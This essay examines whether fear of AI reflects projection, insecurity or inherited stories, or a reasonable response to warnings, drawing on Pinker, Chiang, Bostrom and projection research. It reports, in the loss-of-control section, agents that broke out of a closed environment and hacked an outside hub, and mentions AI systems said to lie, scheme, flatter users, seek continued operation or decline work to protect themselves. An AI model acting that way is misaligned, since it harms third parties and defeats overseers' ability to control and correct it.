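# Is fear of AI a projection of human insecurity, or a reasonable response to expert warnings?

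## What is being argued about

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, years before chatbots made AI famous, that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. AI researchers, company founders and at least one Nobel laureate have since made versions of the same argument. Many critics dispute the argument. Others try to explain why people make it, and one common explanation is projection, which means attributing one's own traits, motives or fears to someone or something else, usually without noticing. On this account, people who fear that machines will seize power are mistaking human ambition, aggression or insecurity for a property of computers.

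The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball responded in Prospect, complaining that hardly anyone had looked into the "provenance" of such claims. He traced the story of murderous machines back through the Terminator films and Karel Čapek's 1920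 play *RUR* to *Frankenstein*.

### Explaining the speaker and assessing the claim

Hubinger made a claim about the world. Anyone who wants to assess it has to look at what AI systems do, what would have to go wrong, and what it would take to kill eight billion people. Ball's question about provenance concerns Hubinger and people like him: why do they believe this? Possible answers include films, money, friends, temperament and evidence. (Evidence does belong on the list. People quite often believe things because they have good grounds for them.)

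Coxon's most quoted sentence makes it easy to confuse what people think about the risk with whether the risk is real, because it reports what AI builders believe. Hubinger confirmed that he and his colleagues believe it, and Fortune (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, to the same effect. That is decent evidence that some senior people at one developer sincerely think extinction is possible, but whether they are right is a separate question.

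*Lemoine Syndrome*, a short post on a University of Southampton blog, makes the projection claim in its simplest form. It argues that humans evolved to read one another's minds, and that when they worry AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged, they are applying that habit to something that has no mind. It says scientists with Nobel prizes do this as readily as anyone else. The diagnosis depends on the post's unqualified assertion that AI does not feel, want or fear anything. Attributing wants to a machine is a mistake only if the machine has none, or has nothing that would make it behave as if it did.

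*The Hinternet's On Doomerism* offers a broader diagnosis. Doomerism may be a general condition of the present, prone to fasten on climate change at one moment and AI at another, while the people who suffer from it take themselves to be responding rationally to a concrete threat. (The essay credits Coxon with the 10 per cent estimate, which was Hubinger's.)

Most critics mix the two responses. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, so talk of its "goals" describes regular outputs, not their causes. That argument is about machines, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on who gives the warnings. Seymour also explains the warnings as "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it, because a technology that could end the world seems worth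 a great deal of investment. He grants that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but a warning can work as advertising even if the speaker doesn't intend it to.

Andrew Sharp does much the same in a different tone in *Some of All Fears* (2026). He describes AI leaders as zealous, inexperienced outside San Francisco and shut in an echo chamber, and says they are determined to "project that anxiety onto the whole world". He uses "project" to mean something closer to "broadcast", with the leaders spreading their fear to other people, whereas *Lemoine Syndrome* describes them as attributing human wants to machines. Sharp also disputes the scenarios themselves, pointing out that launching a nuclear weapon takes several humans at several steps and that most large financial institutions keep backups that no network can reach. These objections could be right even if his description of the leaders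 is unfair.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, assesses forecasts of extinction but says little about the psychology of the people who make them. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that he calls these forecasts prophecies because they all rest on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but they concluded that anyone attempting it would have to overcome severe constraints. This is a stronger reply to Hubinger than anything about his temperament, but it does not refute him, because an untestable assumption may be true.

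A few writers deliberately separate judging an argument from explaining or criticizing the people who make it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern behind decades of technological doom predictions, from nuclear winter to overpopulation, but concedes at the start that the reasoning behind each one deserves separate consideration. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* grants that extreme worry is not a sign of error, then argues that language models cannot decide anything. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers the psychologist's arguments before complaining about his conduct.

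When readers can't check a claim themselves, the speaker's reasons for making it are plainly relevant to whether they should believe it. This is the one case where they are. Hardly anyone who read Hubinger's 10 per cent figure could check it. They could only decide whether to trust it, so how Hubinger arrived at it matters a good deal.

### Four fears under one name

"Fear of AI" covers at least four things: lost jobs, misuse by people, loss of control, and extinction. Projection could plausibly explain some of these fears but not others.

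Some fear of AI is about losing jobs. A patient told the doctor Grant Blashki, "I think I've got anxiety about AI", and Blashki (2026), in *'I think I have AI anxiety'*, describes this as a persistent unease well short of clinical anxiety. Someone who expects an employer to replace them with software is insecure in the ordinary sense, but they aren't attributing a motive to the software, since the motive is the employer's. Whether the fear is reasonable depends on the labour market.

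Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm. *Dnews' Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει* (2026), a Greek explainer on how AI could destroy humanity, gives the example of designing new lethal viruses and separates malicious use from systems that escape control. In misuse the malice is human, and nobody doubts that some humans are malicious. Critics of extinction talk often take this fear seriously. Ball lists disinformation, attacks on internet services and perhaps bioweapons among the real dangers.

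Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. In July 2026 a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Commentators still disagree about how much autonomy the agents had. Coxon says they acted entirely on their own, while the Los Angeles Times blames handlers who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. Either way, OpenAI could still pause evaluations and add monitoring afterwards, so the episode was at most a small and temporary loss of control.

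This is the fear that projection might explain, because it assumes a machine would pursue a goal. In the usual example given by people who hold this fear, engineers tell a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all the matter on Earth, including people, into paperclips. The machine has no hatred or ambition, yet people disagree about whether such stories still attribute human motives to it.

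Extinction fits the list only loosely because it describes how badly things end, rather than what happens, as lost jobs, misuse and loss of control do. Misuse or loss of control could lead to extinction, but either could also stop well short of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in an essay of 12 September that agents might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a loss of control on a very large scale, but not extinction.

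An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A world in which people survive but AI systems permanently make every important decision would count. Vermeer's constraints on killing everyone do not apply to that outcome, and Hubinger's 10 per cent figure does not include it.

Both of the larger fears involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Singal notes that the word has no precise definition, and Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that could keep growing in that way. No such system exists, and the people giving the warnings say so. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no extinction risk because they are not clever enough to outsmart people at that level, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher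 Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Neither the clumsiness of today's chatbots nor the Hugging Face attack settles what such a system would do.

Ball and Seymour also object that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way. This objection is about where attention should go, so it doesn't explain why people warn of extinction and only partly addresses whether they are right. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert quoted by Ball, warns against building regulation around "a future fantasy". His warning depends largely on the risk being imaginary, because if the risk were 10 per cent, it would be odd to call attention to it a distraction.

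### Who is afraid

The public, independent researchers and developers each need their own explanation. (A developer, here, is a company that builds the most capable AI models, or a person who works on them there.)

Most members of the public encounter AI as a better search engine. *Axios' The AI twilight zone* describes a manager who uses it for emails and presentations and doesn't understand the hype, and says that the backlash before September centred on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The question is why a warning about extinction suddenly took hold among such people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's reach with that of earlier, often more senior, figures. Jan Leike's resignation post at OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's at Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. The argument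 was much the same, but the audience had changed. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity rates.

Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. True claims spread this way as easily as false ones. The mechanism may explain much of the public's alarm in September, but it explains Leike's poorly, since he gave his warning two years before the public became alarmed.

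Developers know things about AI that others don't, because they work with the systems every day, including models the public has not yet seen. They also work among colleagues who share their worries. OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to develop AI while avoiding catastrophe, so from the start they attracted people who already thought catastrophe likely enough to work on. Still, developers don't all feel the same way. Coxon said that many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and raced anyway.

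Independent researchers, who know the field but aren't employed by AI developers, disagree with one another. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but finds Coxon's first-hand account of dangerous thinking inside the two companies plausible. The same article says other critics reflexively respond that the companies are just trying to scare people.

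Both warnings and doubts about AI come from inside and outside the industry, so a reader can't pick a side just by deciding whether to trust insiders. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, by contrast, runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers depend on. *CBS News' Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* quotes him as saying that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that such predictions are "not grounded in science".

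Huang also attributes the warnings to ulterior motives, a claim Hong (2026) quotes in the headline *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. But Huang has a financial motive too. Demand for AI chips has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, at $5.3 trillion, and it would sell fewer chips if public fear halted AI development. Anyone who discounts what Coxon or Amodei says because of their motives should discount what Huang says for the same reason.

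The debate involves three separate questions. The first is whether people who fear AI do so because they are projecting or feel insecure. The second is whether that would matter, since a frightened person may also be right. The third is whose testimony deserves weight, since Hubinger, Hinton and Huang all know far more about the technology than their listeners do but cannot all be right.

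## Four versions of the claim that AI fear is projection

People who call fear of AI "projection" mean different things by it. In the strict sense, projecting a trait means attributing one's own trait to someone else. Suppose an ambitious manager hears that a colleague has turned down a promotion. He concludes that she must be holding out for a bigger one, because that is the only reason he would turn one down. He knows he is ambitious and would cheerfully say so.

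Defensive projection is the stronger claim that people project to avoid seeing an unwelcome trait in themselves. For example, a married man who is tempted to have an affair can't bear to think of himself as that sort of person, so he starts accusing his wife of flirting. Watching her keeps him from thinking about himself. To diagnose this in someone, a critic would have to show that the person has the trait, that they find it unwelcome, and that accusing somebody else keeps them from noticing it. None of the writers below tries to show all three.

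Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, motives or thoughts to something that is not human. For example, a driver whose car won't start on a cold morning might say that it doesn't want to get out of bed, even if the driver had no trouble getting up. The trait has to be human, but it doesn't have to be a fault or one the driver shares.

One person can do more than one of these at once. An executive who expects a machine to be as ruthless as he is would be both projecting and anthropomorphising. Academic usage doesn't clearly separate the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as a tendency to "project" human-like qualities onto other things, while *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) defines it as a tendency to attribute them. The second paper also credits the Greek philosopher Xenophanes with an early version of the complaint,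 since he criticised people for projecting human traits onto their gods. In this loose sense, anyone who finds a chatbot cheerful is projecting, but that doesn't mean they are insecure.

Anthropomorphism can't explain fear by itself, either. Language, an emotional tone, a pair of eyes or skill at a human task can prompt people to treat a machine as a person, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. But people who do this often like it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* reports that human-like traits can make users more willing to follow a system's instructions and more likely to feel supported by it. So critics also have to explain why people attribute ambition or malice to machines rather than kindness. They have blamed primate evolution, Silicon Valley business practice, wounded pride and old stories.

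### Dominance

Steven Pinker blamed evolution in 2015, when the website Edge asked a large group of thinkers about machines that think. AI dystopias, he answered, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a line that Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, repeats with approval. Pinker gave the argument at greater length in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). In the same year the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind modern machine learning, made much the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Put together, it runs like this:

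1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Humans have both intelligence and a drive to dominate because natural selection, which is a competitive process, gave our ancestors both.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection. People build them and set their goals.
4. Therefore, a highly intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, and people who assume that it would are mistaking a quirk of one primate species for a law about intelligence.

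Some people do make the inference that Pinker attacks. They reason that because humans used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, a machine smarter than us would do the same to us. This argument uses human behavior to predict the behavior of something that isn't human.

Zador and LeCun support the argument with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, though males occasionally fight. If intelligence produced the urge to dominate, female elephants should have it too, since there is no obvious reason to think they are less intelligent than males. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge is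 linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Pinker had made a similar point jokingly, suggesting that AI might develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to annihilate anyone.

The elephants do show that intelligence isn't enough to make an animal want power. But they are weak evidence about what engineers will get when they train a machine, because elephants, like us, are products of evolution and machines are not. Pinker claims only that no law forces intelligent agents to become megalomaniacs, which is hard to dispute, but a result that isn't inevitable may still be likely. Zador and LeCun go further, asking why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answering, "It wouldn't." But if intelligence and goals are separate, a very intelligent machine could have nearly any goal, including a terrible one.

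The premise that machines lack evolved drives can lead to worry as well as comfort. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave about AI risk. Five guests took comfort from the premise. Another agreed that a machine need not have an instinct for self-preservation, but said that whether it has one will depend on how people design it, and counted that dependence as a safety risk.

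The dominance argument is aimed at people who imagine something like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films. It doesn't apply to someone who fears a machine that wrecks the world while pursuing a dull goal that people gave it. Pinker answers that fear separately. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because, he argues, they require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant. Neither this answer nor the usual counter-argument, instrumental convergence, depends on claims about alpha-male psychology. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals make the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation.

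An AI system that sought control over people when nobody had trained, told or encouraged it to would be evidence against the dominance argument. The evidence would be stronger if more capable systems did this more often. Pinker seems to accept that such evidence matters, because he cites its absence, writing that none of the programs of 2019 had made a move toward taking over the lab. That claim is harder to make now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026, though breaking into a company falls short of taking control of it, and commentators disagree about how far people had encouraged the agents. Pinker also described AI systems as idiot savants, good only at well-defined tasks in environments that don't change, and the attack makes that description outdated.

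### Self-portrait

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the fear comes from somewhere much more local than the primate brain. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from an example of Elon Musk's. An AI has the job of picking strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, and eventually it destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, Chiang says, so why do so many technologists take it seriously? His answer is roughly this:

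1. "Superintelligence" is such a vague idea that one could picture it in almost any form with equal justification. It might be a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to understand.
2. Technologists nevertheless picture something that pursues one goal, grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and ignores the damage.
3. Silicon Valley companies behave in just this way, and the people who run them think it normal.
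4. Therefore, technologists imagine a ruthless maximiser because they are used to ruthless companies. They have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Chiang lists resemblances between technology companies and the superintelligence that technologists fear. Facebook's motto used to be "Move fast and break things". Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Technologists insisted for two decades that governments should not regulate the internet, and when they imagine a superintelligence, they assume it will have no off switch.

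Chiang was also puzzled that the imagined machines can solve problems no human can, yet never question whether covering the planet in strawberries is a good idea. He found an answer in corporations, which are already powerful without having what psychologists call "insight", the ability to recognise one's own condition. The people in charge of a corporation may have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

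The technology executives Chiang describes are more like the ambitious manager than the jealous husband, though his language sometimes suggests defensive projection. He says that the process is unconscious, and he compares his essay to a wake-up call from a therapist. But defensive projection requires people to find the trait unwelcome, and Chiang complains that the executives think disruption is splendid. He writes that Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing "because that's the attitude they adopted", and that they saw nothing wrong with it until they imagined something better at it than they were.

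The argument works best for the people Chiang names. It works less well for Nick Bostrom, a philosopher rather than a startup founder, who published *Superintelligence* three years before Chiang's essay. If executives got the idea of a ruthless maximiser from his book, they didn't need to base it on themselves, though they might still have found it unusually easy to believe. The argument is also a stretch for someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked for AI companies but didn't run one.

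Chiang supplies a good test of his own argument, apparently without meaning to. He considers the idea that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct, and objects that Mark Zuckerberg should then be giving the loudest warnings, but is in fact "pretty complacent about AI". This is a fair reason to doubt that the warnings are a trick, but it is also a reason to doubt Chiang's explanation. Facebook is his leading example of a company that breaks things, so if running such a company makes people imagine a ruthless machine, Zuckerberg should be especially afraid. One man proves little, but Chiang's explanation would be weaker if heads of aggressive companies turned out to be no more afraid of such machines than heads of cautious ones, or if people who had never been near Silicon Valley imagined the same machine independently.

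Chiang grants that the fears are probably genuine but says that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He clearly thinks they don't, partly because of the limits of machines in 2017, when the best game-playing program used techniques that were useless for physical tasks and no robot could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs. The portrait argument alone shows at most that technologists have poor grounds for picturing this particular machine. In one respect it supports their fears, because if corporations really do pursue a single goal regardless of the harm, then powerful things that behave this way already exist. Scott Alexander made a related reply in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), treating the market as one case of something more general.

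People still make this argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised it in an interview with the writer Amanda Gefter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that people model their "AI fantasies" on big corporations. Chiang himself broadened it in 2021, when he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) takes up his remark. It classifies a model's tendency to flatter its users as a problem with the technology, and the question of who pays for its electricity as a problem with capitalism.

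The wider claim covers far more people, including anyone who expects to lose a job to software, but it is no longer about projection. A worker who fears what an employer will do with AI is making a guess about the employer, quite possibly a good one, and isn't attributing the worker's own motives to anything.

### Insecurity

A blunter explanation is that clever people don't like the idea of something cleverer. Koçak and colleagues found one podcast guest who argued this. In the study's condensed version the argument goes as follows:

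1. Prominent men in science have often been the smartest people around.
2. A machine that became smarter than them would threaten their status and their identity.
3. The threat leads them to campaign for the suppression of AI, and it colours what they say about existential risk.
4. Therefore, talk of existential risk reflects male status anxiety and is not an objective assessment of the risk.

Strictly speaking, this isn't projection, because a scientist who is afraid of coming second has attributed only intelligence to the machine. It becomes a projection argument, and a better one, if we add only that someone who has always felt that being clever entitled him to be in charge may expect a cleverer machine to feel the same way. That would explain why he fears that machines will rule him and doesn't merely envy them.

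The argument is unusual among sceptical ones because it assumes that machines may outdo the smartest people alive. Many sceptics deny this, and it is a large part of what people worried about AI claim. The guest concluded that the fear is badly founded, but the machines could still be dangerous even if people fear them out of vanity.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Doom*, Miao (2026), a software engineering writer who calls herself an AI optimist, makes a similar diagnosis of people in the industry, but the doom they predict is different. Her "prophets" say that AI will surpass humans, replace most workers and divide society into winners and losers. She says that anyone who believes this must also believe that human worth equals cognitive output, that relationships exist for validation and utility, and that the point of life is to win. She thinks the prophecy comes from a "stunted,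 wounded place".

But you don't have to believe any of those things. Someone could think a person's worth has nothing to do with their output and still predict that companies will dismiss people whose output a machine can match. That person would have more reason than most to find the prospect upsetting. Miao's stronger points are about the economy rather than psychology. She cites a 2025 MIT report that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots failed to produce a measurable financial effect, and she observes that societies which once needed 90 per cent of their people to farm did not end up with 90 per cent of them idle. Whether the predictions about jobs are wrong depends on facts like these, not on the psychology of the people who make them.

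Other writers extend the diagnosis to everybody. Rijsdijk, in *The Machine as Mirror*, says that people who discuss AI as an apocalypse are really talking about "the terror of not being needed". This is a very plausible account of people who are anxious about their work, and Grant Blashki's patient might well have agreed with it. It is much less plausible for Evan Hubinger, whose stated worry is that everyone will die.

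*Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) makes a still broader claim by applying to AI the idea that fear of a monster is really fear of the self. On this reading, people who worry about depending on AI are uncomfortable with human limitations, those who worry about losing control of it are anxious about their autonomy, and those who worry about a rogue AI often fear "our own destructive capabilities". Some of this may be true, but it is hard to say what a fear that was simply about AI would look like on this approach, and so hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

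The status argument is much easier to test. If it is right, the people whose standing depends most on being clever should be the most afraid. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are hard to fit to that prediction. Both have reputations that rest on their intellect, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in the same field. Yet Hinton warns of catastrophe, while LeCun helped to write *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Pinker, a Harvard professor, isn't frightened either. A few exceptions don't disprove a tendency, but a larger comparison would if it found no connection between fear and how much people's self-respect rested on their intelligence.

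Developers fit the argument badly for a different reason. The podcast guest said that threatened men push to suppress AI, but Hubinger and Dario Amodei are helping to build it. A man who built a machine cleverer than himself would lose his place as the cleverest, but he would presumably also become very famous, and it isn't obvious which would affect his pride more.

### Inherited stories

The remaining argument explains the fear without reference to anyone's character. On this account people expect machines to rebel because they have been hearing about it all their lives. Two of the podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' study said so, and other writers have supplied further steps:

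1. For centuries people have told stories in which an artificial being turns on its maker.
2. Someone who grows up with these stories comes to see rebellion as the natural next step once a machine is clever enough.
3. Chatbots talk, so they resemble the characters in the stories far more closely than earlier machines did.
4. Therefore, people's fear of an AI takeover comes from their culture and not from a rational assessment of what the machines are likely to do.

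The stories are certainly old. *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021) traces the golem, a man shaped from clay and brought to life with a ritual of words, to medieval Jewish mysticism in the German-speaking lands. Secular writers later turned him into the wide range of figures people know today. *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?* (Oancea, 2025) goes back further and finds the theme of a creation rebelling against its creator in Lucifer. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of humanlike machines the "Frankenstein complex".

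The stories may also affect what people expect. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Nautilus in *AI Is the Black Mirror* that a century of science fiction has trained people to expect a machine mind, but that today's systems are "something quite different in nature, structure, and function". She compares them to a mirror, which shows a face without having one. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell makes the point about language using Sora, an AI system that generates videos. She says nobody who asks Sora for a video worries that it will fight to stay switched on so that it can finish. It doesn't talk to us, so we don't think of it as a conscious being.

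But the old stories don't all encourage fear. Gelbin counts both the Terminator and Superman among the golem's descendants in popular culture. Oancea notes that literature presents AI as utopia as well as dystopia, and proposes that people see it as a threat only when it challenges the definition of being human. If she is right, the stories alone don't produce the fear. People must also feel that the machine is encroaching on something they thought was theirs, so insecurity would still be part of the explanation.

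Gefter examines newer stories. She thinks people fear a machine that wants something, since "a machine that knows a lot doesn't scare us". Well-known speakers such as Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeat reports of AI systems that lied or schemed, but she thinks they leave out what the researchers told the systems to do. Companies choose to publish some of these reports themselves, and Gefter suspects they do it because a frightening product sounds powerful. People then pass the reports on like ghost stories. So on her version, speakers and companies are still adding to the culture that people inherit.

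This version explains the public's fear better than the other three, since most people have seen a film about a killer robot and very few have run a technology company. But because these stories are so widely known, it can't explain why people in the same culture disagree. Hinton, LeCun, Coxon and Jensen Huang have presumably all heard of the Terminator. To explain their disagreement, a critic would need to show that the frightened ones had absorbed more of the stories or been more affected by them.

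A comparison between cultures would be a better test. The podcast guests who made the argument mentioned that exposure to fiction about robot takeovers differs between cultures. If people who grew up with stories about friendly robots were just as worried as equally informed people who grew up with stories about murderous ones, then the stories probably have little effect on how much people fear AI.

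A looser version of the argument, which traces the fear to old stories in general, is harder to refute. Musk's strawberry-picker doesn't rebel or hate anyone, so it seems to owe little to *Frankenstein*, but it does resemble other stories. Pinker points to King Midas, the genie and the Monkey's Paw, in which someone gets exactly what they asked for and regrets it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already comparing learning machines to a genie in 1950. Folklore is large enough to contain a precedent for almost any fear, so finding one shows very little about where the fear came from. Wiener may have got his worry from the genie, or he may have had the worry first and used the genie to explain it to non-mathematicians.

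Gefter's case rests partly on culture, but she also relies on Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque Foundation for Science, to conclude that there is no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live. Di Paolo thinks that a system could care about its own survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and on their surroundings and can fail. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works too hard and, when asked to do something strenuous, might suggest leaving the job until tomorrow. An AI system that turned down work to protect itself would count against Gefter's conclusion if nothing in its instructions or training had led it to do so.

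A system without such a will would not necessarily be safe. Mitchell agrees with Gefter that today's systems have no wish to survive, but she told Gefter that giving them access to a bank account could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

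## What psychology shows about projection and about who fears AI

If people fear AI because they are projecting, psychologists should be able to detect it. Psychologists have run experiments on projection since at least the 1950s, and there is decent evidence that people see their own faults in one another. More recently, psychologists have asked thousands of people how they feel about AI, and there is decent evidence about who worries about it. But they have mostly studied the two separately, so very little evidence connects them.

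### Do people see their own faults in others?

Sigmund Freud thought of projection as a defence, and many of his followers assumed that people who project a trait don't know they have it. The psychologist David Holmes reviewed the experiments in 1968 and found nothing to support that assumption. *Stereotypes Focus Defensive Projection* (Govorun, Fuegen and Payne, 2006) reports that he found evidence of projection only when people knew they had the trait. He was still unconvinced when he returned to the subject in 1978. This casts doubt on Ted Chiang's claim that technologists have "unconsciously" made a devil in their own image.

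Holmes also described complementary projection, in which a frightened person sees other people as frightening rather than frightened. This isn't projection in the strict sense, because the trait the person sees in others differs from their own. But it fits a nervous person's fear of AI better than strict projection does, because few people see chatbots as nervous.

In 1997 Leonard Newman, Kimberley Duff and Roy Baumeister proposed a new explanation of defensive projection that didn't rely on Freud's unconscious. A man who is insecure about his masculinity, for example, might try not to think about it. Trying to suppress a thought tends to make it come to mind more easily, so when another man does something ambiguous, "effeminate" is the first word that occurs to him. In one of their experiments, people received unflattering feedback about themselves, tried not to think about one of the bad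 traits it described, and then judged somebody else. They saw more of the trait they had been suppressing.

On this model the man wants to protect himself, but seeing the trait in somebody else needn't make him feel any better. Seeing it there may just be a side effect of trying not to think about his own. Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer reached much the same view in a 1998 review of the evidence for seven of Freud's defence mechanisms. They accepted that people project, but suggested that this may be a by-product of defence. A summary of a research grant for work on the 1997 model, published by Grantome, says more bluntly that there was "very little compelling empirical evidence" for defensive projection.

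Govorun and colleagues later asked whether people who feel bad about a particular trait look for it in a group that already has a reputation for it. Their first experiment went like this:

1. The researchers asked 132 students to write for five minutes about an experience at college. Some wrote about a success and others about a failure, either at an intellectual task or at leading people.
2. Each student then had five minutes to list the traits that people at their university associated with sorority women. The researchers said they had picked the group at random, but everyone got the same one.
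3. Two coders, who didn't know which essay a student had written, marked the traits that implied a lack of intelligence, such as "ditzy", or a lack of leadership.
4. The researchers gave a trait 20 points if it came first on a student's list, 19 if it came second, and so on, to measure how readily it had come to mind.

Students who had written about an intellectual failure thought of unintelligent traits sooner than the others did. These traits made up 19 per cent of their lists, compared with 11 to 14 per cent in the other three groups. Similarly, students who had written about failing as leaders thought of poor leadership sooner.

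The effect is real but modest. The students who had failed intellectually didn't list a larger number of unintelligent traits, and they were describing a stereotype rather than giving their own opinion. Writing about an intellectual failure might also have brought the subject to mind, so the researchers ran a second experiment comparing threats to the participant with threats to an acquaintance. Over four studies, they report that people whose self-image had been threatened also judged members of stereotyped groups more harshly on the trait in question.

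The role of stereotypes matters for AI because films have given intelligent machines a reputation for ambition and violence. Someone uneasy about their own ambition might therefore be especially likely to project it onto AI. If so, inherited stories would help determine where people project. But this is a guess, because the targets in these experiments were people, and moving a trait a few places up a list is very different from believing that machines will take over the world.

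The best evidence that projection protects people comes from *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (Schimel, Greenberg and Martens, 2003). The researchers told participants that they were high or low in repressed anger, then let some of them rate another person's anger. Those told they were high in it saw a lot of anger in the other person. Participants who could project anger this way then produced the fewest anger-related words when completing word fragments, which suggests that anger was less on their minds. In a second experiment, about dishonesty, those who could project it rated themselves as less dishonest.

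Govorun and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have looked for benefits of this kind and failed to find them. Laboratory research therefore gives some support, at least by analogy, to the claim that frightened technologists see their own traits in machines. The further claim that they do this to avoid facing those traits rests on mixed results.

### When people treat machines as human

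In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tried to explain why people treat some things as human and not others. They proposed that people anthropomorphise more when what they know about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they want to understand or predict what it will do, and when they lack company.

The theory predicts that a chatbot will seem more human than a spam filter, because it talks. It also predicts that an AI system will seem more human if it does surprising things, and that lonely people will be more inclined than others to see AI as a friend.

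The three causes don't include ambition, guilt or aggression. Loneliness is the closest of them to insecurity, but a lonely person wants company, so under the theory they have a reason to like the chatbot rather than fear it.

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies in which people were more likely to anthropomorphise something when they had more need to make sense of it, for instance because it seemed unpredictable. But unpredictability is also a good reason to be wary of a powerful machine. If an AI agent keeps doing things that its operators didn't expect, they may start talking about what it "wants" and worrying about it. A critic who overlooks the unpredictability might conclude that the talk caused the worry.

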